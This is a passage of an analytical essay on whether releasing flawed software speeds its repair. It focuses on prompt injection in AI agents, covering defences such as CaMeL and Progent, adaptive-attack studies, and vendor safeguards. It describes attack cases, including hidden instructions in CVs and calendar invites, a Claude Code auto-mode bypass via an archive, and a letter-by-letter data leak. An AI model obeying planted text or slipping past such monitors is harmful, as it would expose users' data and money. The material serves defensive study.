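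Defenders of early release could therefore say that TLS 1.3 was better because people had spent two decades breaking its predecessors. Paterson and van der Merwe also point out that the tools for analysing such protocols matured only after 2008, so the IETF could not have worked this way in the 1990s. They took part in the new process they are judging. It was also slow, taking about four years, during which websites had to keep using TLS 1.2 or something older.

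Even TLS 1.3 came with a known limitation. To save time, a returning visitor's browser can send data in its first message, and someone who intercepts that message can send it again. A careless shop might then process the same order twice. The IETF warned about this in the specification and did not claim to prevent it. But websites can refuse this early data, so the limitation is much easier to avoid than a flaw in the whole protocol.

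### Recall, withdrawn before launch

Microsoft's Recall takes a picture of a Windows user's screen every few seconds so the user can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on new "Copilot+" computers on 18 June. Within two days of the announcement, privacy regulators were questioning Microsoft about it (Meyer, 2024, *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature*). The security researcher Alexander Hagenah then published a tool that extracted information from Recall's unencrypted database.

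Microsoft first promised to encrypt the database and leave Recall off unless the user turned it on. On 13 June, it also cancelled the broad release so that volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would get the feature first. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) acknowledges that it had heard "a clear signal" before any customer had the product.

That September, Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) set out a thorough redesign:

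- Recall stays off unless the user chooses it, and users can remove it from Windows altogether.
- Windows encrypts the pictures and the search index. It handles the keys in an enclave, an isolated part of memory that even the computer's administrator can't read.
- The user has to prove their identity, normally with a face or fingerprint, before searching.
- A filter, on by default, tries to keep passwords and card numbers out of the stored pictures.

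Microsoft's own attack specialists tested the design for months, and an outside company tested it too. Insiders received a preview in November 2024, according to Voss. Other owners of Copilot+ computers could use Recall from April 2025, ten months later than planned.

The redesign still left gaps. In March 2026, Hagenah reported to Microsoft that the encryption was sound but the program that displays the pictures runs outside the enclave. Malware with only the user's permissions can insert code into that program, wait for the user to log in to Recall, and copy the decrypted pictures. Microsoft replied that this was within Recall's documented design and closed the case, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

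Microsoft has a point, since malware on someone's computer can already do a lot of damage. But Recall can also give malware a record of what the user did before it arrived. And in 2024 Microsoft said Recall's design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when a user logs in, which is roughly what Hagenah's tool does.

Even so, Microsoft agreed to change Recall's default less than a month after announcing the product, whereas it took 27 years to block macros across Office. No customer had yet built anything on Recall, so a safer default delayed the product and caused Microsoft some embarrassment but did not break customers' existing work. The security gaps that remained after release also affected fewer people, since under 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in April 2026, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security*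 (2026).

Recall also had an advantage that most products lack, because a new Windows feature attracts journalists, regulators and researchers before it goes on sale. A small company's product might attract none of them. Public criticism before release also couldn't settle whether people should keep such a record at all. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that by October 2026, Microsoft was testing another app, Project Pantheon, which saves only what the user selects.

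### HAWK and public competitions

Cryptographers often invite attacks on a new design before anyone relies on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions in which teams submit complete specifications and anyone can try to break them. AES, the cipher that now protects much of the world's data, came out of one of these competitions and became a standard in 2001. The full version of AES has withstood every significant attack since then, according to *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026).

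Digital signatures let a computer check that a message really came from its sender. In 2022, NIST asked for new ones that would be safe even from quantum computers. In May 2026, it advanced nine candidates to a third round (NIST, 2026). One was HAWK, although NIST thought its "relatively novel security assumptions" needed more study, as quoted by a participant in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

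That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in the field. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. On a small test version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack but were much weaker than their designers had thought.

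Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. HAWK was out of the competition by the next day, according to Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026), and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* confirms that the designers withdrew it. No one had deployed HAWK, so there were no installations to replace.

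Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored its security. But Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that this would have made it too inefficient to compete. HAWK therefore had much the same problem as a product with a known, unsolved flaw, because the available repair would have defeated its purpose. Its designers gave it up, which was easier for them than it would be for a company because they had no customers to lose and NIST had eight other candidates.

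The competition attracted knowledge and effort without a wide release. Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human researcher reached similar results later in the week of Anthropic's announcement. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) separately disproved another of the scheme's security claims. Researchers can build a reputation by breaking a candidate, so they have an incentive to look for flaws even if no one is harmed. Van der Merwe found the same incentive with TLS 1.3, where researchers published work in leading venues before the protocol was final.

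But HAWK also shows how review before release can fail. Experts had examined it for two years before the attack, and if NIST had chosen it earlier, companies might already have been using it. Another candidate, SIKE, was still under consideration late in an earlier NIST competition when researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop.

### What reviewers can check in advance

Defenders of early release can reply that these were unusually easy to examine. A signature scheme has a narrow function and a precise specification, and others can often check a claimed break by running the attack to see whether it recovers the key. TLS is more complicated, but researchers could still build a model from its specification and search that model for attacks. Recall does many more things and runs alongside many other programs, and its reviewers left more gaps. It is harder still to specify everything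 an agent should and shouldn't do when it reads an email from a stranger.

This is a strong reply, and real use can expose faults even in precisely specified systems. Researchers had published several proofs that the older TLS connection process was secure, but in 2014 the Triple Handshake attack broke it by combining steps that the proofs had not considered together. TLS 1.1 had already dropped the weak encryption that Logjam later exploited, but many servers still supported it. Programmers can also make mistakes when turning a sound design into code, and Anthropic says Mythos found such errors in several major cryptographic libraries.

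These faults are good reasons to keep looking for flaws after release, but not to release a product with a serious flaw its developer already knows about. If the developer doesn't know how attackers will use the flaw, as with BEAST, it can still release the product to a small group of users first, as Microsoft did with the Insiders.

### The trouble with arguing from history

Four cases are too few to show how often release leads to repair. These four also aren't a random sample. They are all famous, and whether a flaw becomes famous depends partly on how it turned out.

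Suppose companies release 100 kinds of product, each with an unsolved flaw, and somebody eventually repairs 20 of the flaws. If historians write about 90% of the repaired flaws but only 10% of the others, readers will hear of 18 successes and 8 failures. It will look as though release leads to repair 69% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

This *selection bias* can also work in the other direction. A flaw that lasts for decades is easier to remember than one repaired in six months, because it produces lawsuits, government alerts and anniversary articles. The lags in the table may therefore be much longer than usual. TLS 1.3, Recall and HAWK are also memorable partly because people caught something before release. A careful review that found nothing, even though attackers later found a flaw, would make a poorer example of caution.

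A product that a company never released leaves even less evidence. Nobody records how attackers would have exploited it, what good it would have done, or whether the company's engineers would have found a fix anyway. For example, historians can count the victims of Melissa but not the people who would have gone without a useful tool if Microsoft had held back macros in the 1990s.

The causes of a repair are also hard to separate because they tend to increase together. As a product gains users, its maker earns more, attackers have more reason to target it, and regulators notice it. Researchers also improve their tools over the same period. Any of these could explain a fix that arrives in the tenth year.

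Comparisons within one product avoid some of these problems. For example, a difference in popularity can't explain why Chrome's repair for request forgery came before any repair for tracking. But that comparison is about adopting a repair rather than finding one. To test whether release speeds up the search, we would need two similar products with the same unsolved flaw, one on general sale and the other still in testing. None of these histories includes such a pair.

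## Whether prompt injection can be fixed at all

Developers would learn little from even a perfect comparison between a released product and an unreleased one if the flaw could not be fixed. Prompt injection got its name in 2022 and still has no general fix, and David C of the NCSC gives a reason to expect that it never will have one.

### Why the SQL fix has nothing to attach to

The NCSC post compares what happens inside a database with what happens inside a language model:

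1. A database engine treats commands and data differently. A command is something the engine does, and data is something it stores or uses.
2. A parameterised query relies on this difference. Whatever a visitor types, the engine can't interpret it as a command.
3. A language model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both just earlier tokens.
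4. The model therefore has no built-in boundary at which a developer could insist that the CV is only data.

David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be "totally mitigated". On this view, training a model to ignore planted instructions, or marking which text is data, only adds a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that doesn't have one.

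David C's account of SQL is right. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) also contrasts SQL, which a parser processes by well-defined rules, with a language model, whose behaviour is opaque and probabilistic. But David C also says memory tagging solves the confusion at its root, which overstates its effect, because attackers can sometimes guess the tags. Some older flaws were therefore never fixed as completely as his comparison suggests.

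The step about tokens is weaker, because a model that predicts the next line of a play has to track who is speaking, and could in principle also track whose words are instructions. This doesn't establish that it could do so reliably enough for security.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that it can't. Suppose a model has to judge from its internal representation of a text whether the text came from a trusted source, and half of the texts did. The lowest possible error rate is:

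½ (1 − *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If *d* is 0.98, even the best possible method of telling them apart is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that an attacker can reword or encode a message in endless ways, while training covers only a finite number. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

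This shows that training examples can't prove a model safe, but it doesn't show that a working attack always exists. The theorem also concerns a property slightly different from safety, that an agent's decisions never depend on how someone words or encodes a message. An agent that obeyed every stranger's email, however worded, would have this property, while one that refused strangely encoded emails would lack it but might be safer. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to outside software.

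### Building separate channels into the model

Several research groups have tried to give models the missing boundary between the developer's instructions and untrusted text. *StruQ* (2024) introduced "structured queries", in which ordinary software puts the developer's prompt and the untrusted text in separate parts of the input, marked by special separators. A filter removes any copies of the separators from the untrusted text so that an attacker can't fake one. The researchers then train the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt.

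*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separators but changes the training. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains that SecAlign teaches the model to prefer following instructions from the trusted part over those from the untrusted part. In the original tests, StruQ stopped handwritten attacks but remained vulnerable to computer-optimised ones. SecAlign cut the success rate of optimised attacks to less than a quarter of StruQ's.

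Later tests were less encouraging. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that both methods made models somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims. Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which attacks optimised against SecAlign scored 0.88 on one benchmark and 0.46 on another, where 1 means complete success for the attacker.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and normally a word gets the same numbers whether it appears in an instruction or in data such as an email. ASIDE rotates the numbers for data tokens, so the model processes the two kinds of text differently from the start. An attacker can't undo the rotation by typing something. In tests, models trained this way separated instructions from data much better, without losing performance,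 and resisted more attacks.

ASIDE weakens the claim that there is nowhere to apply a fix, because developers can mark data with a label that outsiders can't forge. But the model still has to learn from examples how to treat labelled text. A database engine determines the command before it fills in the values, whereas a model's output depends on all the text at once.

Some of that dependence is necessary. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise a report of a software problem. The agent finds that the problem depends on another one and summarises both, which is probably what the user wanted. A strict rule against acting on anything in the data would prevent this. Some developers instead train models to rank instructions, putting the developer's first, the user's next and those in web pages or emails last. The model still has to recognise instructions, and even if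 it follows no planted ones, false information can lead it to fill in the wrong address or amount. Christodorescu and colleagues expect separation to prevent many prompt injections but not all.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Developers can leave the model unchanged and mark untrusted text in the prompt or screen it with a separate detector. Both methods are easy to add to an existing product. They often do very well against a fixed list of known attacks, but an attacker who fails can try something else.

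In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks used plenty of computing power to revise a text repeatedly, based on how the defended system responded. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and the table covers nine of them. The other two mainly stop users from misusing a model themselves.

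| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to follow only the marked prompt | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model with a successor to SecAlign | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
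| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The tenth, Data Sentinel, also failed, but on a different measure. MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, and the two prompting defences as few as 1%.

Each automated attack was a search that could use many attempts, and some searches could see the detector's score for how suspicious an input was, so these percentages don't mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would work. The tests also differed between defences, which makes the table a poor guide to which defence is best. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having because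 they stop unsophisticated attacks.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used Gemini 4 Argon to attack a range of models. The most robust was Gemini 4 Argon itself, which resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% with the largest budget tested. These results are a large improvement on the defences of 2025, although the tests aren't directly comparable.

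*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests checking a model's replies with ordinary code instead. The researchers hid secrets in a model's instructions and tested nine arrangements of defences against an adaptive attacker, which made more than 20,000 attempts to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only one that held was the code check, which examined each reply before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such code can easily recognise a password, but a confidential fact in somebody's inbox is much harder to detect because it can be expressed in any words.

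### CaMeL and an email to the boss

Ordinary code can also limit what an agent does after it reads untrusted text. In CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, a model writes a small program to do this before the untrusted text is opened. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a user's request that an assistant "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe".

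Suppose an outsider has sent the user a calendar invitation that contains instructions to forward private emails. In an ordinary agent, the same model reads the invitation and chooses the next action, so it might obey. The safer design divides the work:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
entries = read_calendar(day="today")
schedule = ask_second_model("List these meetings by time", entries)
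send_email(to="john.doe@example.com", body=schedule)
```

2. Ordinary software runs the program. It reads the calendar and stores the result as `entries`, without showing it to the model that wrote the program.
3. A second model, which has no tools, turns the entries into a readable schedule. If it obeys the invitation, all it can do is return different text.
4. The software sends that text to John Doe.

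The user's request alone determines the *control flow*, which is the actions the program takes and their order. The program has no step that opens the user's emails, and nothing in the calendar can add one. The *data flow*, which is where each piece of information goes, sends the calendar entries only to the body of one email. An attacker can still change what that email says, for example by adding a false message that a meeting has moved.

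CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels before it uses a tool. If the user had asked to send the schedule to whoever organised the three o'clock meeting, the address would come from the calendar, and an attacker could have supplied it. The software could detect this from the label and ask the user before sending anything. The labels serve a similar purpose to the capabilities Hardy wanted for the Tymshare compiler.

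This design closely resembles a parameterised query. The program is complete before the calendar entries arrive, just as a database command is complete before the visitor's text arrives. The older kind of fix can therefore be applied to the software around a model, even if it can't be applied to the model itself. David C similarly advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model, and cites CaMeL as an early example.

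The protection makes an agent somewhat less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and email, an agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With CaMeL, the agent also processed almost three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run. None of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

CaMeL's designers found ways to leak information past their own system. For example, an attacker may be able to make a program stop with an error only if a private document contains certain information. Anyone who can tell whether the program stopped then knows whether the document contains it. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent planted text from making a summary misleading.

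### What the safer designs give up

CaMeL uses one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six patterns prevent untrusted text from triggering harmful actions, each with some loss of flexibility.

| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't do anything new or respond to what it finds |
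| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads untrusted text | The agent can't change the plan, and attackers can still alter what goes into an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only something simple, such as yes or no | The agent loses details that don't fit the permitted answers |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | The model in charge can't react to what the text says |
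| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before it reads untrusted text | The program has to anticipate what the task will need |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply can miss details of what the user asked |

With the map-reduce pattern, a recruiter could have a separate copy of the model score each CV against fixed criteria. Hidden text in a CV could then raise that candidate's score but couldn't change anyone else's. The hidden instruction in David C's example might still work, so the pattern doesn't ensure that the best person gets the interview, but a candidate could get much the same result by lying about experience.

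Programming assistants lose much more. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the assistant sees other people's code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. It can't read the explanations or examples that programmers often need.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead, where a developer can work out in advance what the agent needs to do.

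### Tests of defences outside the model

Defences that looked strong against fixed attacks have failed before, so Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every action against rules about what the task requires, against an adaptive attack as well. They used a small open model and 24 simulated user tasks. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack, written to get around Progent, did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

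This is encouraging but weak evidence. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds this kind of defence, and they tried only one handwritten style of adaptive attack. They acknowledge that disguising the attack as routine business may have made the agent less likely to obey it. The agent also completed fewer tasks while under attack with Progent (27.1%) than without it (45.2%).

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a larger test with ten defences and five main models. Their attacker could see only whether a planted text had worked, and used a language model to rewrite it six times. On GPT-4o-mini, an older, weaker model, the rewriting raised the success rate against the PIGuard detector from zero to 28%. Defences that restrict actions mostly held up better. Progent let through 7.7% of attacks on the same model, and CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. But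 CaMeL also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models, so the drop from 84% to 77% may understate what other developers would lose.

Progent reduced usefulness by at most seven percentage points in these tests, compared with 18 in Narisetty and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that they used their small model both to write Progent's rules and to do the tasks.

The wording of the user's request also mattered. Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of request:

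- "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" states the action and all the details.
- "Pay the bill" in a named file states the action but leaves the amount and the recipient to the file.
- "Do all the tasks on my TODO list" leaves even the choice of action to what the agent reads.

Attacks on GPT-4o-mini without a defence succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the more precise kinds. Filters struggled most with open requests, because an attacker can write a planted instruction as an ordinary item on the to-do list. Progent and two similar defences kept the success rate at 11% or less for every kind of request. But on many of the open requests, Progent and one of the others did this by restricting the agent to reading, which lets it read the list safely but prevents it from doing most of what is on it.

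Programming agents are also hard to protect with these defences. *INFUSE* (2026) tested five models on 200 combinations of attack and task for each defence. Its adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent did not measurably improve security, but a defence inside the model did. A programming agent often types commands freely instead of choosing from a list of tools, so its actions are harder to describe in rules. The result applies only to those adaptations, and a better one might succeed.

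### People can be fooled too

Someone defending AI agents might point out that people also follow false instructions. An accounts clerk may pay a forged invoice, yet companies still employ clerks. It seems unfair to expect an AI model to be impossible to trick when no employee is.

But a sensible company doesn't rely on the clerk's judgement alone. It may limit how much one person can pay, require a second signature for large sums and have someone phone the supplier before changing its bank details. The general principle, which Christodorescu and colleagues call "Human Weak Link", is to design security on the assumption that people will make mistakes. The comparison with people therefore supports giving agents limited powers rather than free use of a bank account.

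David C recommends a simple version of such a limit, in which a model reading someone's text has only that person's privileges. A stranger can't open the user's files, so an agent shouldn't be able to open them while reading a stranger's email.

Some safeguards that work for people, such as a second check, are weaker for models. If two clerks each miss 5% of forged invoices, and their mistakes are independent, only one forgery in 400 gets past both. If two copies of a model that also misses 5% check the invoices instead, a forgery that gets past one will probably get past the other, and close to one in 20 could still get through. Using different models would help only if they made different mistakes. Nasr and colleagues found attacks that got past a model and several detectors together.

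An attacker with access to the model that a company's agent uses can also practise in private and send only the version that works, whereas a clerk would become suspicious long before the 150th forged invoice. Practising on the company's own agent is riskier, because failed attempts may show up in its logs, and David C advises companies to look for them.

### Guarantees for some tasks

The bookkeeping agent that pays invoices shows what a developer can promise now. The agent has to read the amount and the recipient from the invoice, so its developer can't stop an attacker from influencing them. But ordinary code can block payments to any account that isn't on the customer's list of suppliers, and any payment above $5,000. If the code is correct and the agent can't change the list or the limit, no planted text can make the agent pay an unlisted account. An attacker could still inflate a real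 supplier's bill to $5,000, and a person has to approve each new supplier.

A developer can make similar promises about other agents whose permitted actions are known in advance, such as one that answers customers from a fixed list of options or emails a schedule to a named person. These promises cover the agent's actions but do little to guarantee that its summaries are true. They also depend on someone writing the right rules and correctly recording which text came from outside.

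No comparable guarantee exists for an agent that must work out what to do from whatever it reads. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve risky actions, which has the same weakness as Microsoft's macro warnings.

The premise that prompt injection can be fixed therefore holds for narrow agents, if their users can accept the limits. For general-purpose agents, nobody has proved it true or false. The best defences for narrow agents rely on principles that Narisetty and colleagues trace to the 1970s, such as checking every action and granting no more access than a task needs. Developers of these agents can adopt a known remedy, much as PHP's developers could in 2000, but nobody has yet invented one for general-purpose agents.

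## What releasing agents has done for their security

Companies began selling general-purpose agents in 2025, before anyone had found a general fix for prompt injection. These releases are the most direct test so far of the argument that shipping flawed software speeds up its repair, because the companies knew about the flaw and a great deal of security work followed. It is harder to tell how much of that work the releases caused.

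### Releases and security work side by side

| When | Releases | Security work |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ChatGPT, at first without tools | Simon Willison gives prompt injection its name |
| 2024 | | Researchers publish StruQ and SecAlign, and OpenAI trains automated attackers to find indirect injections |
| August 2025 | Anthropic's Chrome agent, for 1,000 people | Anthropic tests and improves its safeguards during the pilot |
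| October and November 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas, Google's Antigravity and the first version of OpenClaw | Anthropic reports fewer successful attacks on browser agents |
| December 2025 | | OpenAI retrains the Atlas agent against an automated attacker |
| February and March 2026 | OpenClaw becomes famous | OpenAI announces Lockdown Mode, and Anthropic adds "auto mode" to Claude Code |
| June and July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Lockdown Mode reaches ordinary accounts, and OpenAI describes a stronger attacker, GPT-Red |
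| August 2026 | OpenClaw 2.0 | Anthropic makes auto mode the default |

The vendors mostly admitted that the problem was open. Two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI wrote that it expected to work on prompt injection "for years to come". Google responded to attacks on Antigravity, its new programming tool, by listing data theft and the running of hostile code through prompt injection as "known issues" that it was working to fix (Willison, 2026, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*). When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, its programming agent, it warned that the safeguard "may still allow some risky actions". OpenClaw's *Security trust model* advises users to "assume the model can be manipulated".

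### A small pilot and a public launch

Anthropic's Chrome pilot and OpenAI's Atlas launch were two months apart and involved similar products, so we can roughly compare a small release with a large one. Anthropic started with 1,000 users, published the success rates of its own test attacks, and opened the agent to more subscribers as those rates fell.

OpenAI released Atlas to the public straight away. Within days, users demonstrated attacks on it, and Fortune describes one that used buttons with hidden "copy to clipboard" actions. This is some evidence for the learning premise, since outsiders started testing the product's security as soon as they could get it.

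But the security update OpenAI announced that December responded to attacks its own automated attacker had found, not to customers' experience. OpenAI could feed attacks seen in real use into the same process, but the attack it demonstrated came from the laboratory. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

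Judging by what the two companies have published, Anthropic's pilot produced at least as much evidence of improvement as OpenAI's public launch and exposed far fewer people. OpenAI may have learned other things from the launch that it has good reason to keep secret.

### What the companies built

OpenAI's biggest investment was in automated attackers. In July 2026, it announced that it had trained one, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. GPT-Red learns by attacking a varied group of models while they learn to defend themselves. The test scenarios include fraudulent payment instructions, theft of cloud credentials and turning off two-factor authentication (The Hacker News, 2026).

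OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train the models it sells. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which is four months older. This improvement may not carry over to text that an outsider plants in a web page or an email.

OpenAI also built Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make, so an attacker who tricks the model has fewer ways to get stolen data out. It does not stop the model from reading or obeying hostile text. Willison likes it because ordinary software enforces the limits, so an attacker can't remove them by tricking the model. But he infers that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect users against a determined data thief. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

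Anthropic concentrated on permissions. Claude Code can ask its user to approve commands, which protects the user only if the user reads the requests. People could turn the requests off with an option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic has offered two alternatives:

- A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives fewer "constant permission prompts" as one of its purposes.
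- Auto mode has a second model review each action and block those that go beyond the user's request or seem to come from hostile text.

Anthropic compared auto mode with human review. It recruited 1,053 paid developers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

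This is *approval fatigue*, the habit of agreeing to requests that are nearly always harmless. The same problem made Microsoft's macro warnings ineffective, but Anthropic measured it in a controlled study. Anthropic could have run that study before selling Claude Code, although watching customers switch off the requests may have shown it what to test.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans from 14 August 2026. Less than two weeks later, Willison reported an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who said it worked 80% of the time. The attack got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive and then run an innocent-looking program, which loaded a hostile file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Claude never followed a planted instruction, so this was not prompt injection in the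 strict sense, and a test of prompt injection alone might have missed it. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running such agents in a sandbox.

Bug bounties may not cover flaws that a vendor already knows about. Google does not pay for the known issues in Antigravity. Anthropic refused to pay the researcher Ayush Paul, who had got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer by leading it through a series of web links, one letter at a time. Anthropic said it had already found the hole. It closed the hole by stopping the tool that fetches web pages from following links on those pages. A bounty can pay for single bugs like this one, but it gives outsiders little reason to work on the underlying weakness.

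### Are newer models harder to trick?

Developers publish a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with most new models. The tests change too much between reports for readers to track resistance to indirect prompt injection from one model to the next. The table combines system-card results with other published tests. The GPT-6 figures are the least certain because Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, took them from another blog's reading of OpenAI's system card.

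| Published | System | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Browser agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and improved safeguards | Anthropic's own attacks | 2.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Code in auto mode, with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 72 scenarios written by an outside company | 0 of 720 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 2.87% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 4.20% |
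| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Attacks revised by AI agents, with up to 150 queries | 13% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | The same, with the largest budget tested | 34% |

The only sensible comparisons in the table are between the two GPT-6 models and between the two Gemini results. GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% doesn't show that it is safer than Gemini 4 Argon, because Argon faced an attacker that kept revising its attacks. Also, some rows describe a model alone, while others describe a whole product with extra safeguards.

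The perfect score came from a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, which kept the scenarios secret from Anthropic. Even so, the true success rate may not be zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, a true rate as high as 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. But there were ten attempts at each of the 72 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario probably tend to fail together. If they always did, the test would be equivalent to only 72 independent attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 4%.

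A public challenge gave a similarly encouraging result. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting anyone to email Fiu, an OpenClaw assistant, and try to make it reveal the contents of a secrets file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages, but nobody got the secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, and its security instructions were only a few lines long.

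The challenge was easier for Fiu than a real attack might be:

- Fiu had instructions not to reply, because replies cost too much. Attackers therefore got almost no feedback, and they sent only about three emails each on average. Irarrázaval thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.
- After about 500 emails, Fiu noted in its memory that they were probably part of a security exercise.
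- At first it read emails in batches, so an obvious attack made it suspicious of the rest. Irarrázaval later had it read each email separately.
- The challenge didn't measure whether Fiu could still act on genuine requests.

Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection but still wouldn't trust an agent with unlimited permissions. The experiment is also an argument for smaller releases, since it attracted 2,000 attackers to one assistant without putting any customers at risk. The model use cost a little over $500.

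A company can also misjudge its progress by counting the successful attacks it has collected for training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with new kinds of attack.

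The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The most effective new attack succeeded against it on 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% against the other copy. Training on the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of the three other comparisons, which used a different training method or a second small model.

He and colleagues think PISmith found a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, and reused them with different wording. When they rewarded an attacker for finding new techniques, training on its attacks worked much better. After that training, attackers who could revise their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the test tasks.

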